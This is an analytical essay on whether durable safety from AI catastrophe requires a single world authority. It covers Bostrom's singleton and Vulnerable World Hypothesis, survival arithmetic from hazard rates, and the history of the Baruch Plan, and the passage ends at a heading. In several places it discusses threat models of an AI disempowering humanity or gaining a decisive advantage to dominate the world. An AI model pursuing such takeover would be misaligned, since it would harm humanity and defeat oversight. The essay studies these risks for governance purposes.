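# Does Lasting Safety from AI Catastrophe Need a Single World Authority?

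## What a singleton is and what lasting security requires

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. An effective world government would be one, and so would a machine so powerful that nobody could defy it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the term its standard definition in *What is a Singleton?* Writers on artificial intelligence took it up because they worried about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one badly designed or badly used system could do irreparable damage to the whole world, someone has to restrain every actor able to build one, for as long as the technology exists. Some writers conclude that only an authority above all others could do that. Others think that several independent powers could keep their AI safe, and keep the peace, without an authority above them.

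### Bostrom's definition

The agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, which Bostrom says include taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton can take many forms. Bostrom counts both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as singletons. A friendly superintelligent machine would also qualify if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Two of his examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and those values and their holders together make up an "agency" in his broad sense. In the other, a self-enforcing moral code spreads across the world. If its followers must favour one another, and can monitor one another and enforce compliance well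 enough, then once enough agents live by the code, the rest have a selfish reason to join. For Bostrom, such a code counts as a singleton only if it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society, so a universal habit of politeness would not qualify.

A singleton could also contain many agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent one might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed. Whether something counts as a singleton also depends on its domain. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach.

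On Bostrom's account, all these structures share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party, acting sensibly for itself, helps bring about a result that is worse for everyone. His first example is the arms race.

The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar order, in which several independent agencies hold power at the top and none can overrule the rest. Scholars of international relations would call a world with two such powers bipolar, but here it counts as multipolar. Today's world is multipolar; for example, nine states have nuclear weapons, by Bostrom's count in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and none can command the others. A multipolar order can still have a good deal of law and cooperation.

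One way a multipolar order could become a singleton is for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination also requires more than the ability to destroy. A state that can ruin its rivals has no decisive strategic advantage if they can still ruin it in return. An AI might wreck civilization without ever being able to rule it, so a world can be unsafe even if nobody can take it over.

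A party with a large lead also does not always use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to rule the world, though its arsenal may have been too small to be decisive. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom holds that much of what stops humans from exploiting such an advantage would not stop an artificial system. For instance, an AI might not share people's reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

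### Three readings of "only a singleton"

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely true than not. The claim that lasting safety from AI catastrophe requires a singleton is separate, and either could be true without the other. A singleton might arise by conquest in a world that would have been safe without one, or the world might need a singleton and never form one.

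The strength of the claim that lasting safety requires a singleton depends on how "singleton" is defined. For example, the major states could agree to cap compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, and maintain the cap in any of three ways. Under mutual watching, each state inspects the others' data centres and would respond to a breach by building more of its own. Under binding enforcement, every state keeps its army, but a breach triggers joint penalties that no member can veto or ignore. Under a monopoly of force, one agency commands all the forces capable of stopping a breach, and no state could resist it.

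On the wide reading, a singleton is any order that solves all global coordination problems. Mutual monitoring or deterrence would qualify if it worked. Pablo, who created the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on the singleton, similarly counts humanity as a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. But if avoiding AI catastrophe is itself a global coordination problem, any order that avoids it for good has solved that problem, so the claim that lasting safety needs a singleton is nearly true by definition. It isn't entirely so, because the world might be safe without coordination if defence became so easy that each party could protect itself. The wide reading also drops half of the original definition, which requires an agency able to fend off every threat to its own supremacy. An order can solve its coordination problems without such an agency, so showing that lasting safety needs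 a singleton in the wide sense doesn't show that anybody needs to rule.

The middle reading requires binding rules with assured enforcement, but the rules can be quite limited in scope. Bostrom argues that the dangers he describes are a reason to have institutions that can reliably settle very high-stakes disputes, such as those over arms races and great-power war. He argues that these institutions need not be able to make states cooperate on many other matters. Under the middle reading, states could still set their own taxes.

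On the narrow reading, one agent must hold a monopoly of force. Bostrom's argument also allows for this, since it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. Both versions appear in his discussion of a weapon that gives an overwhelming advantage to whoever strikes first. A global authority could order all such weapons dismantled and inspect as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep an arsenal as a buffer against anyone who tries to rearm.

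Much of the later argument depends on what happens when a strong state refuses to admit the inspectors. If only a party with overwhelming force can compel it to, the middle reading amounts to the same thing as the narrow one. But if a group of roughly equal parties can reliably compel it together, assured enforcement does not require a monopoly of force. The dispute worth having is over these two readings and whether safety needs even the middle one.

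### The catastrophes at issue

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out four kinds of disaster that recur in this literature. The first is loss of control, in which AI disempowers humanity while pursuing goals that conflict with humanity's interests. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes three existential outcomes of losing control: extinction, durable disempowerment, and a collapse too severe to recover from. The second kind of disaster is misuse, in which malicious or careless people do enormous harm with AI, for example by making biological weapons. The third is war between great powers over AI. The fourth is permanent tyranny, or lock-in, in which a set of rulers, values or institutions can no longer be changed.

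Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence, if built soon, would probably cause human extinction. They rated four possible courses for the world against each danger. In the first, states build the capacity to halt frontier AI development and eventually halt it. In the second, the US government races to gain unilateral control over AI worldwide. In the third, governments mostly leave AI companies alone. In the fourth, governments hold one another back by threatening sabotage.

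| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the judgements of the two researchers, who favour the halt. A reader who thinks alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its designers or humanity intend) is easier than they do would rate several cells differently. No course scores low on lock-in, so none scores low on all four dangers. The US national project, which comes closest to a singleton in the narrow sense, does well on misuse because fewer people hold the technology, but badly on the other three dangers.

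For the comparison to be fair, the list has to include permanent tyranny. The essay *Singleton* argues that a single world government would improve the outlook for most large risks, but that a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk. Without tyranny on the list, the comparison would count the disasters a singleton prevents but not the one it is best placed to cause.

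### Durable security in numbers

Security is durable when the total risk of catastrophe over all future time stays well below certainty. To make that exact one needs the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe in a given period, given that none has happened before it. Write h₁ for the hazard in the first year, h₂ for the second, and so on. The chance of getting through n years is the product

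(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

Each hazard is conditional on having survived so far, so the formula does not assume that the years are independent of one another. It does treat catastrophe as final. Some authors use a lower threshold. Bostrom, for example, defines devastation as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A civilization could live through several such events, so with this threshold "survival" means never suffering one, and the algebra stays the same.

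With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 0.004%. If safety policy cuts the hazard to a constant 0.1%, the chance of survival is about 37% over a thousand years and close to zero over ten thousand. The tenfold cut only makes the same odds apply to a period ten times as long. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) states the general result that any constant annual chance of survival below 100% gives a probability of exactly zero of surviving forever.

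In a third case, the hazard is 1% a year for the first ten years and then halves every decade. The yearly hazards add up to 10% in the first decade, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, and their total approaches but never reaches 20%. The chance of surviving forever is about 82%. Eubanks has a helpful measure for such cases, called "years at risk". The infinite future here carries as much danger as 20 years at the starting rate.

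The rule behind the three cases is that, when every hazard is below 1, the chance of surviving forever is above zero if and only if the hazards have a finite sum. For any hazard h, 1 − h is at most e^(−h), so the product above is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero. If the sum is finite, the hazards eventually stay below one half, where 1 − h is at least e^(−2h), so the remaining product is above zero. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the continuous-time version, in which the probability of survival is e raised to minus the area under the hazard curve.

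A falling risk is not enough for lasting security. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) considers hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which shrink towards zero and yet leave only an infinitesimal chance of surviving them all. The same problem arises with smaller hazards that start at 1/100 a year and continue with 1/101, 1/102 and so on. When the yearly chances of survival are multiplied together, the fractions cancel, and the chance of surviving n years is 99/(99 + n). That is about half after a century, 9% after a thousand years and 1% after ten thousand. It keeps falling towards zero, so catastrophe is certain in the end even though the risk falls every year.

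So the speed of the decline matters, and in practice it depends on how fast protection improves relative to danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the hazard is the product of two terms. The danger from technology grows as (1 + t) raised to some power k, where t is time, while safety measures shrink the risk as 1/(1 + t)². With k below 1, the total risk is finite. With k above 1, it is infinite and the chance of lasting survival is zero, even if k is below 2 and the hazard is always falling.

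The condition still allows the hazard to rise at times, as long as the sum stays finite. If the future has an end, a low constant risk can also be good enough. A hazard of 1 in 100 trillion a year, sustained for the trillion years until some physical limit, adds up to about 1%, according to the EA Forum post *what is existential security*. The post also quotes an example from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, in which the risk starts at 1% a century and falls by a tenth each century, leaving a chance of just over 90% of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks such a decline may be easier to achieve than it sounds, partly because good institutions built now lower the risk in many later centuries, and partly because there may eventually be no new dangerous technologies left to discover.

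### The condition applies to a singleton too

This arithmetic does not depend on the number of powers. A world authority with a constant 0.1% annual chance of losing control of its AI, or of falling to a tyrant, has the same 37% chance of getting through a thousand years without catastrophe as a multipolar order with that hazard. In the simplest model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, where the hazard depends only on the level of technology, a civilization that freezes its technology at a risky level faces a positive hazard forever and so is certain to perish eventually. A singleton might do better than the model allows by lowering the risk at a given level of technology, but it would have to keep lowering it.

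Their more hopeful result is that a richer society will give up more consumption for safety, so risk may first rise and then fall as technology advances. That result depends on assuming a planner who decides for all of civilization how much to give up. The assumption simplifies the model, but it is close to what is in dispute here, because in a multipolar order each power pays for its own precautions and shares the benefit with its rivals.

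Eubanks compares two ways to last, being many and being smart. If someone stores copies of their data on drives that each have a 50% chance of surviving the year, replaces the failed drives and adds one more every year, they have about a 29% chance of keeping the data forever. This fails if there is any constant chance, however small, of losing all the drives together. Several powers on one planet resemble the drives when a failure stays inside one country, as a ruinous economic policy might, but not when a failure anywhere destroys everyone. If ten powers each have a 0.1% annual chance of releasing an AI that nobody can stop, the world's annual risk is about 1%. A singleton removes nine of those ten sources of risk, but it has no spare copy, so in Eubanks's terms it must survive by predicting its environment better and better.

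Which order looks safer can depend on the time horizon. Suppose, using invented figures, that creating a singleton carries a one-off 30% risk of catastrophe and a 0.01% risk each year afterwards, while a multipolar order carries a 0.1% risk each year. The chance of surviving a century is then 90% under the multipolar order and 69% under the singleton. Over a thousand years, the chances are 37% and 63%, and they are equal at about 400 years. Neither order would be durable, because its annual risk never falls.

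## The case that only a single authority can make the world safe

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is the best-known argument that today's world order cannot stay safe. It is about technology in general, with AI as one case among several. Bostrom stops short of calling for a world government, but anyone who thinks the world needs a single authority can take most of the premises for that view from his paper.

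Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent anything. He thinks humanity has so far avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

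Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to illustrate what he means by luck. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Nobody knew that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If he had convinced President Roosevelt, the government might have closed the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason. Scientists abroad would have discovered the method independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass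 and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone who possesses banned materials. In his pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

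- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- A large population of actors has the usual range of human motives. Many are self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

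His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, which is well short of extinction but more than twice the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He sets it there because he wants to know when people would accept drastic changes to avoid the outcome, and someone who values national sovereignty might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

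### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it. How easy it has to be depends on the damage from a single incident. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could release a disease that kills billions, civilization would probably last only a few years. The misuse that Barnett and Scher fear, in which AI helps malicious people make biological weapons, would fit this type, though Bostrom gives no AI example here.

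In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. During the Cold War, missile submarines let both superpowers retaliate after any attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have survived largely intact, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither side wanted. Bostrom's main AI example, a race to build superintelligence, is also of this type. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and giving up its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

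In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. No single emitter could cause that disaster or prevent it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes the development of superintelligence similarly, since everyone able to take part has a reason to, even if the collective risk is enormous. But there are few developers at the frontier, so the AI race is probably more like the Cold War than like climate change.

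Type-0 covers accidents. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

Bostrom counts an accident as Type-0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even when well coordinated. Suppose the leaders of the Manhattan Project had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten years to settle the question. They would have preferred to wait, but fear of a German bomb might have driven them on. Bostrom would class that as Type-2a, because rivalry would have caused the disaster. The same distinction applies to losing control of AI. If a developer releases an unsafe system because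 a competitor is close behind, coordination could have prevented the release. But if a united world studies the matter carefully, builds a superintelligence and turns out to be wrong about its goals, a single authority will not have helped.

### Why policing and global governance remain

Bostrom considers several less drastic remedies and finds none sufficient. Halting technological development would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing things, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. Researchers could, for instance, avoid work on laser isotope separation, which might make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs. This approach would delay the danger, but it is not a lasting solution if protective technologies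 are much harder to develop than destructive ones, or if destructive ones keep their advantage however far technology advances.

Changing people's motives helps most when only a few actors matter. The ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming between two countries that got on as well as Finland and Sweden. Changing motives does little against Type-1 dangers. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows even roughly how many people it would take to cause devastation with a future technology. For illustration, suppose that 10,000 people would use such a technology, and that the number needed to devastate civilization could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Reducing the 10,000 to 5,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between those two figures. The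 chance of that is log₁₀ 2 divided by 4, or about 7.5%.

Greater altruism is also a weak remedy for Type-2b. An action might save each person a small share of their income but devastate civilization if half of humanity takes it. Bostrom thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, the change would protect them only from technologies whose private benefit fell between the two figures.

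Punishment does not deter people who accept their own destruction, even if the police catch every one of them. States usually want to survive, so deterrence between them is a separate question. Secrecy stops a discovery from spreading only until somebody else makes it. Restricting materials works for plutonium but would not work for something as common as glass. Whether it would work for AI depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs.

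Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilize the world would require two capacities the world now lacks. The first is preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. He illustrates an extreme version with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, a hypothetical figure rather than a forecast, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He adds that the system might then pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

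The other capacity is global governance that can make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to. Policing at home would not stop states from attacking one another, and it might make war worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. Some dangers would require both capacities. If one person could release a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to police its territory almost perfectly. A state that declined, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

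He also doubts that governments can safely wait until a danger is obvious. International agreements often take decades, while a popular blogger might explain how to misuse a new biological result within days of its publication. This is an argument for building the capacities early, but he does not say that the world should build them, all things considered. He writes almost nothing about their drawbacks, such as the risk of tyranny, and leaves open whether the vulnerable world is a strong enough reason to accept them.

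### Many actors, honest mistakes and competition

A world can be unsafe even if each actor in it is fairly safe. Suppose 1,000 laboratories, companies or states can each build a catastrophic AI, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them causes one is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Bostrom gives the general rule that when actors each have some independent chance of taking a step, the probability that at least one of them takes it approaches one as their number increases.

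To raise the chance of safety to 99% with 1,000 actors, each would have to become a hundred times safer. Cutting their number to ten would have the same effect, even if none of them became safer. Going from ten actors to one would raise the chance only from 99% to 99.9%. Most of the gain therefore comes from having few actors, which a handful of states could arrange by licensing AI development. Going from ten to one matters more if the danger recurs every year, because the difference in risk compounds. But a single authority does not guarantee a single source of risk, since a world government that allowed 1,000 laboratories to operate would still face 1,000 risks unless it made each laboratory safer.

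None of these actors has to be malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, the step will happen more often than it should, because whoever overestimates its value the most will take it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may have paid too much. If 20 laboratories have each built the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is 64%.

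Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. In this example, requiring a majority of the 20 laboratories to agree would cut the risk to less than one in a billion, while letting one laboratory decide for all would leave it at 5%. So if mistakes are independent, it is better to pool judgements than to hand the decision to one party. The advantage would be smaller if the laboratories shared methods and assumptions, because they would then share many of their mistakes.

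The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle of conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every decision, but a weaker reason to let people act alone when a mistake would be irreversible, because a mistake that killed everyone could not appear in any historical record.

Competition might also destroy what people value without any sudden disaster. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, argued that unrestrained evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent life while gradually eliminating every form of being that we care about. If one of two equally large societies spends part of its resources on art and leisure, and so grows at 2% a year while the other grows at 3%, it will make up less than 1% of their combined size after 500 years. If competition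 favours such an outcome, the only remedy may be a global policy that changes which traits succeed. A policy that bound only some societies would let the others outgrow them, so Bostrom thinks the remedy would require a singleton.

Bostrom does not predict this outcome. He sees no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution leads this way by default, and aims only to undermine confidence that it leads somewhere good. The present is not much of a guide either, because humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium (Bostrom 2009). People in rich countries have far fewer children than would maximize their number of descendants, and biological evolution takes many generations to change that. Even if this outcome did occur, the slower society could survive with a shrinking share of the world's resources as long as the faster one respected its territory, and several powers might be able to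 guarantee that among themselves.

### Objections to the hypothesis

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that individuals and small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon score about equally on an index of lethality per dollar, and that heavier weapons require big support teams.

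This is good evidence against a steady trend, but the hypothesis is about a threshold, and a long flat trend can end in a jump. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Kelly and Sandberg were also writing in 2012 and 2018, before there were AI systems that might do some of a support team's work. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that thieves don't pay what it cost to build a weapon, which would also apply to anyone who stole a trained AI model.

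Hanson's second objection is harder to answer. He thinks extreme but unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, partly because one can also imagine extreme scenarios in which more governance causes the disaster. He wants people to search for new drawbacks of stronger governance as seriously as Bostrom searches for new benefits. Bostrom can accept this because he gives no overall verdict, but anyone who uses his paper to argue for a world authority still has to look for those drawbacks.

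Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but says nobody can test it in the usual sense. It covers every technology people might ever invent, and the danger of each depends on what else exists at the time. Fire, for instance, is less dangerous when there are fire-retardant materials and firefighters. He contrasts the vulnerable world with a "Friendly World", in which civilization-ending capabilities are extremely unlikely to arise even under present arrangements, and he treats the two as ends of a continuum. The difficulty of testing the hypothesis is not evidence that the world is friendly. Nuclear weapons were almost unimaginable a few decades before they existed, and Nielsen thinks such surprises should make people cautious.

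He would prefer to make markets and liberal institutions reward protective technology, perhaps with a tax on dangerous AI. A tax might deter companies, but not the apocalyptic residual. He also asks whether a surveillance system could come with very strong guarantees of liberty, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". Bostrom suggests a similar system that operates only with the permission of several independent parties. Neither has shown that such a system can be built, but if it can, no single party would have to control the most intrusive part of Bostrom's remedy.

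Another response is that fast, open progress is the best protection, because many dangerous technologies have antidotes. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could reduce the need to watch every biologist. If an antidote normally arrives ten years after a danger, doubling the pace of research cuts the exposure to five years. But this works only if an antidote exists and the world survives until it arrives. Bostrom thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear weapons, and a disease that needed only one release to cause a catastrophe might leave no time to develop a vaccine. Faster research also gives legislators and diplomats less time to deal with each new danger.

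People who have faith in progress can also doubt that a world government would use its powers well. Many national governments subsidize fossil fuels although they have the authority to stop. Bostrom says that effective global governance makes the solution to a safe first strike "trivial", because the authority can simply prohibit it. That is true if the authority wants to prohibit it and no interest group has captured it. He can reply that a government can't use a power it lacks, but he has shown only that the power is necessary.

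In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that researchers can find the black balls and leave them in the urn instead of drawing blindly. The map would be useful, but it would also help malicious people find them, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can spread dangerous information. Everyone would then have to avoid the dangerous branches, which is again a problem of global coordination.

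Ćirković also argues that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, because repression would radicalize more people and the state would respond with more repression. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. He relies on the novel and on scholarship about totalitarianism, and has no figures for how many people might be radicalized. By Bostrom's reasoning, a modest effect would not matter much. If halving the residual lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly small amount. Ćirković's worry becomes serious if repression multiplies the residual many times over, or if the surveillance doesn't work.

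### From stronger governance to a single authority

Even if the hypothesis is true, the world would not necessarily need a single authority, since Bostrom would accept powerful multilateral institutions as well as a dominant superpower. The necessary measures would depend on the type of vulnerability.

| Type | What could prevent devastation | How a world of separate states could fail |
|---|---|---|
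| 1: destruction is easy | Near-perfect policing in every territory | One state refuses or is unable to police |
| 2a: powerful actors have dangerous incentives | Reliable agreement among those actors | One of them gains by cheating |
| 2b: many small harms add up | Rules that most people and states follow | Too many states leave the effort to others |
| 0: a technology has a hidden danger | Better foresight | They misjudge the danger, as a single authority might |

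The case for one authority is weakest for Type-2b vulnerabilities, where a few violators do little harm. Dangerous emissions, for example, build up slowly, and governments can hold polluters to account afterwards.

For Type-1 vulnerabilities, the quality of policing matters more than the number of governments. If each of 200 states had an independent 0.01% chance per year of missing a fatal plot, the world's annual risk would be about 2%. A world government with 200 equally good regional police forces would run the same risk. It could lower that risk by raising standards where policing is worst, but so could a group of states able to compel those with weak policing to improve.

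In a Type-2a race, the parties are few and powerful. Bostrom wrote in *What is a Singleton?* that a good singleton would solve coordination problems that "may be unsolvable" among a large number of independent top-level agencies. Two or three governments with frontier AI are not a large number, and they can watch one another more closely than hundreds could, but each is much harder to overrule if it cheats.

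A powerful state that refuses to comply is therefore the hardest case for those who think several powers can keep the world safe. A dominant power could overrule that state alone, but a group of equals would have to agree that the danger justified a confrontation, share the burden, and act in time. As evidence that they would fail, Bostrom notes that decades of effort brought only limited nuclear disarmament, although both superpowers accepted that the threat was real. He also mentions a success, the Montreal Protocol, under which states dealt with ozone depletion without a world government. However, that treaty did not require any state to give up weapons.

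## The forms a single authority could take

A single authority could be a world government, a treaty body or an aligned AI. These forms differ in who makes decisions, who enforces them, how they would stop a party that tried to break away, and what would have to stay true for them to last.

### World government and the atomic bomb

The League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, each followed a world war, as Bostrom points out. After Hiroshima, some campaigners thought the new United Nations was too weak and called for "one world" under a single government. Officials in Washington worked on a narrower plan, for an international authority over atomic energy alone. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains why even that radical idea became respectable. People expected atomic bombs to wipe out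 cities in any future major war, the war that had just ended had discredited ordinary politics, and the atomic scientists had become famous and formed a lobby.

The most detailed plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department in March 1946. They thought inspecting national atomic programmes would not be enough, so they proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use, including those in the United States. States could still build power stations, and the authority would supply the fuel.

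The report did not say whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or handed to the UN, so it left open whether the authority would have any force of its own. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on transparency and cooperation, not immediate punishment. The authority would have spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance". If the authority collapsed, each side would have some plants on its territory, so the world would return to a balance of power instead of a monopoly.

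Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN, made it tougher. In his speech on 14 June 1946, he said the choice was "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His version barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect violators, and the punishment might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would also have had to let outsiders survey its atomic resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty, keep the veto, and punish violators under their own domestic laws. In December, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

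Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had so many obstacles that removing one or two would not have saved it. Control had to come in stages, and any order of stages favoured one side. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets, and Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Neither government much wanted an agreement. American officials relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for many years. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

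Officials were also often misinformed. In January 1946, American war planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs when the country had about 7. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed officials would have succeeded. They think success would have required radically different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position in the world.

They also warn that this is a single case and that AI differs from the bomb in many ways. AI would be harder to control because private companies develop most of it and because its dangers are harder to see than those of a weapon that has already destroyed two cities. But in 2021 they thought that the interests of the great powers were less opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union had been.

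Baruch's dispute over the veto shows the limits of an authority without overwhelming force. He considered it essential to abolish the veto. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, replied that the veto made no difference, because if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war. Baruch's plan formally provided for the assured enforcement that the middle reading of "singleton" requires, but enforcing it against either superpower would have meant a world war.

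### Wendt and Craig on a world state

A true world government would remove that difficulty, because no state would have an army able to resist it. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argued that the world is heading toward one anyway. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence.

Wendt argues that individuals and groups struggle for recognition. They want others to treat them as having a standing of their own, and they will fight if others deny it. He also argues that rivalry among states with no common superior makes war more and more destructive, so leaving these struggles unsettled does more and more harm. He expects the world to pass from a system of states to a society of states, then to a world society, collective security and finally a world state, with each stage developing because the one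 before it was unstable.

In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Shannon objected that very little apart from death is beyond human choice. People who can see a world state coming can organize against it. Wendt accepts that events may block progress toward a world state for long periods. This limits what his theory can contribute to the question of AI, because a world state that arrived after several powers had built superintelligence might come too late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls Wendt "somewhat of an outlier" and reports that practically nobody in these debates supports a coercive, centralized world government.

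The historian Campbell Craig noted in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that the idea of world government was returning to mainstream scholarship. Some scholars envisaged a formal world state, and others something looser. Craig's own interest in a world state comes from nuclear weapons, because deterrence has to work in every crisis and a single failure could destroy civilization. On this argument, rival states with nuclear arsenals can't be safe forever, and only an authority strong enough to take the arsenals away could end the danger.

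The argument is sound if the annual risk of nuclear war never falls towards zero. But a world state would still risk nuclear war, because people would know how to build the weapons and a civil war could turn nuclear. To last, the government would have to keep the loyalty of its own forces and prevent any region from secretly rearming. The same would be true of AI, except that a region might need only a data centre to develop a dangerous system.

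### A treaty body: the MIRI draft

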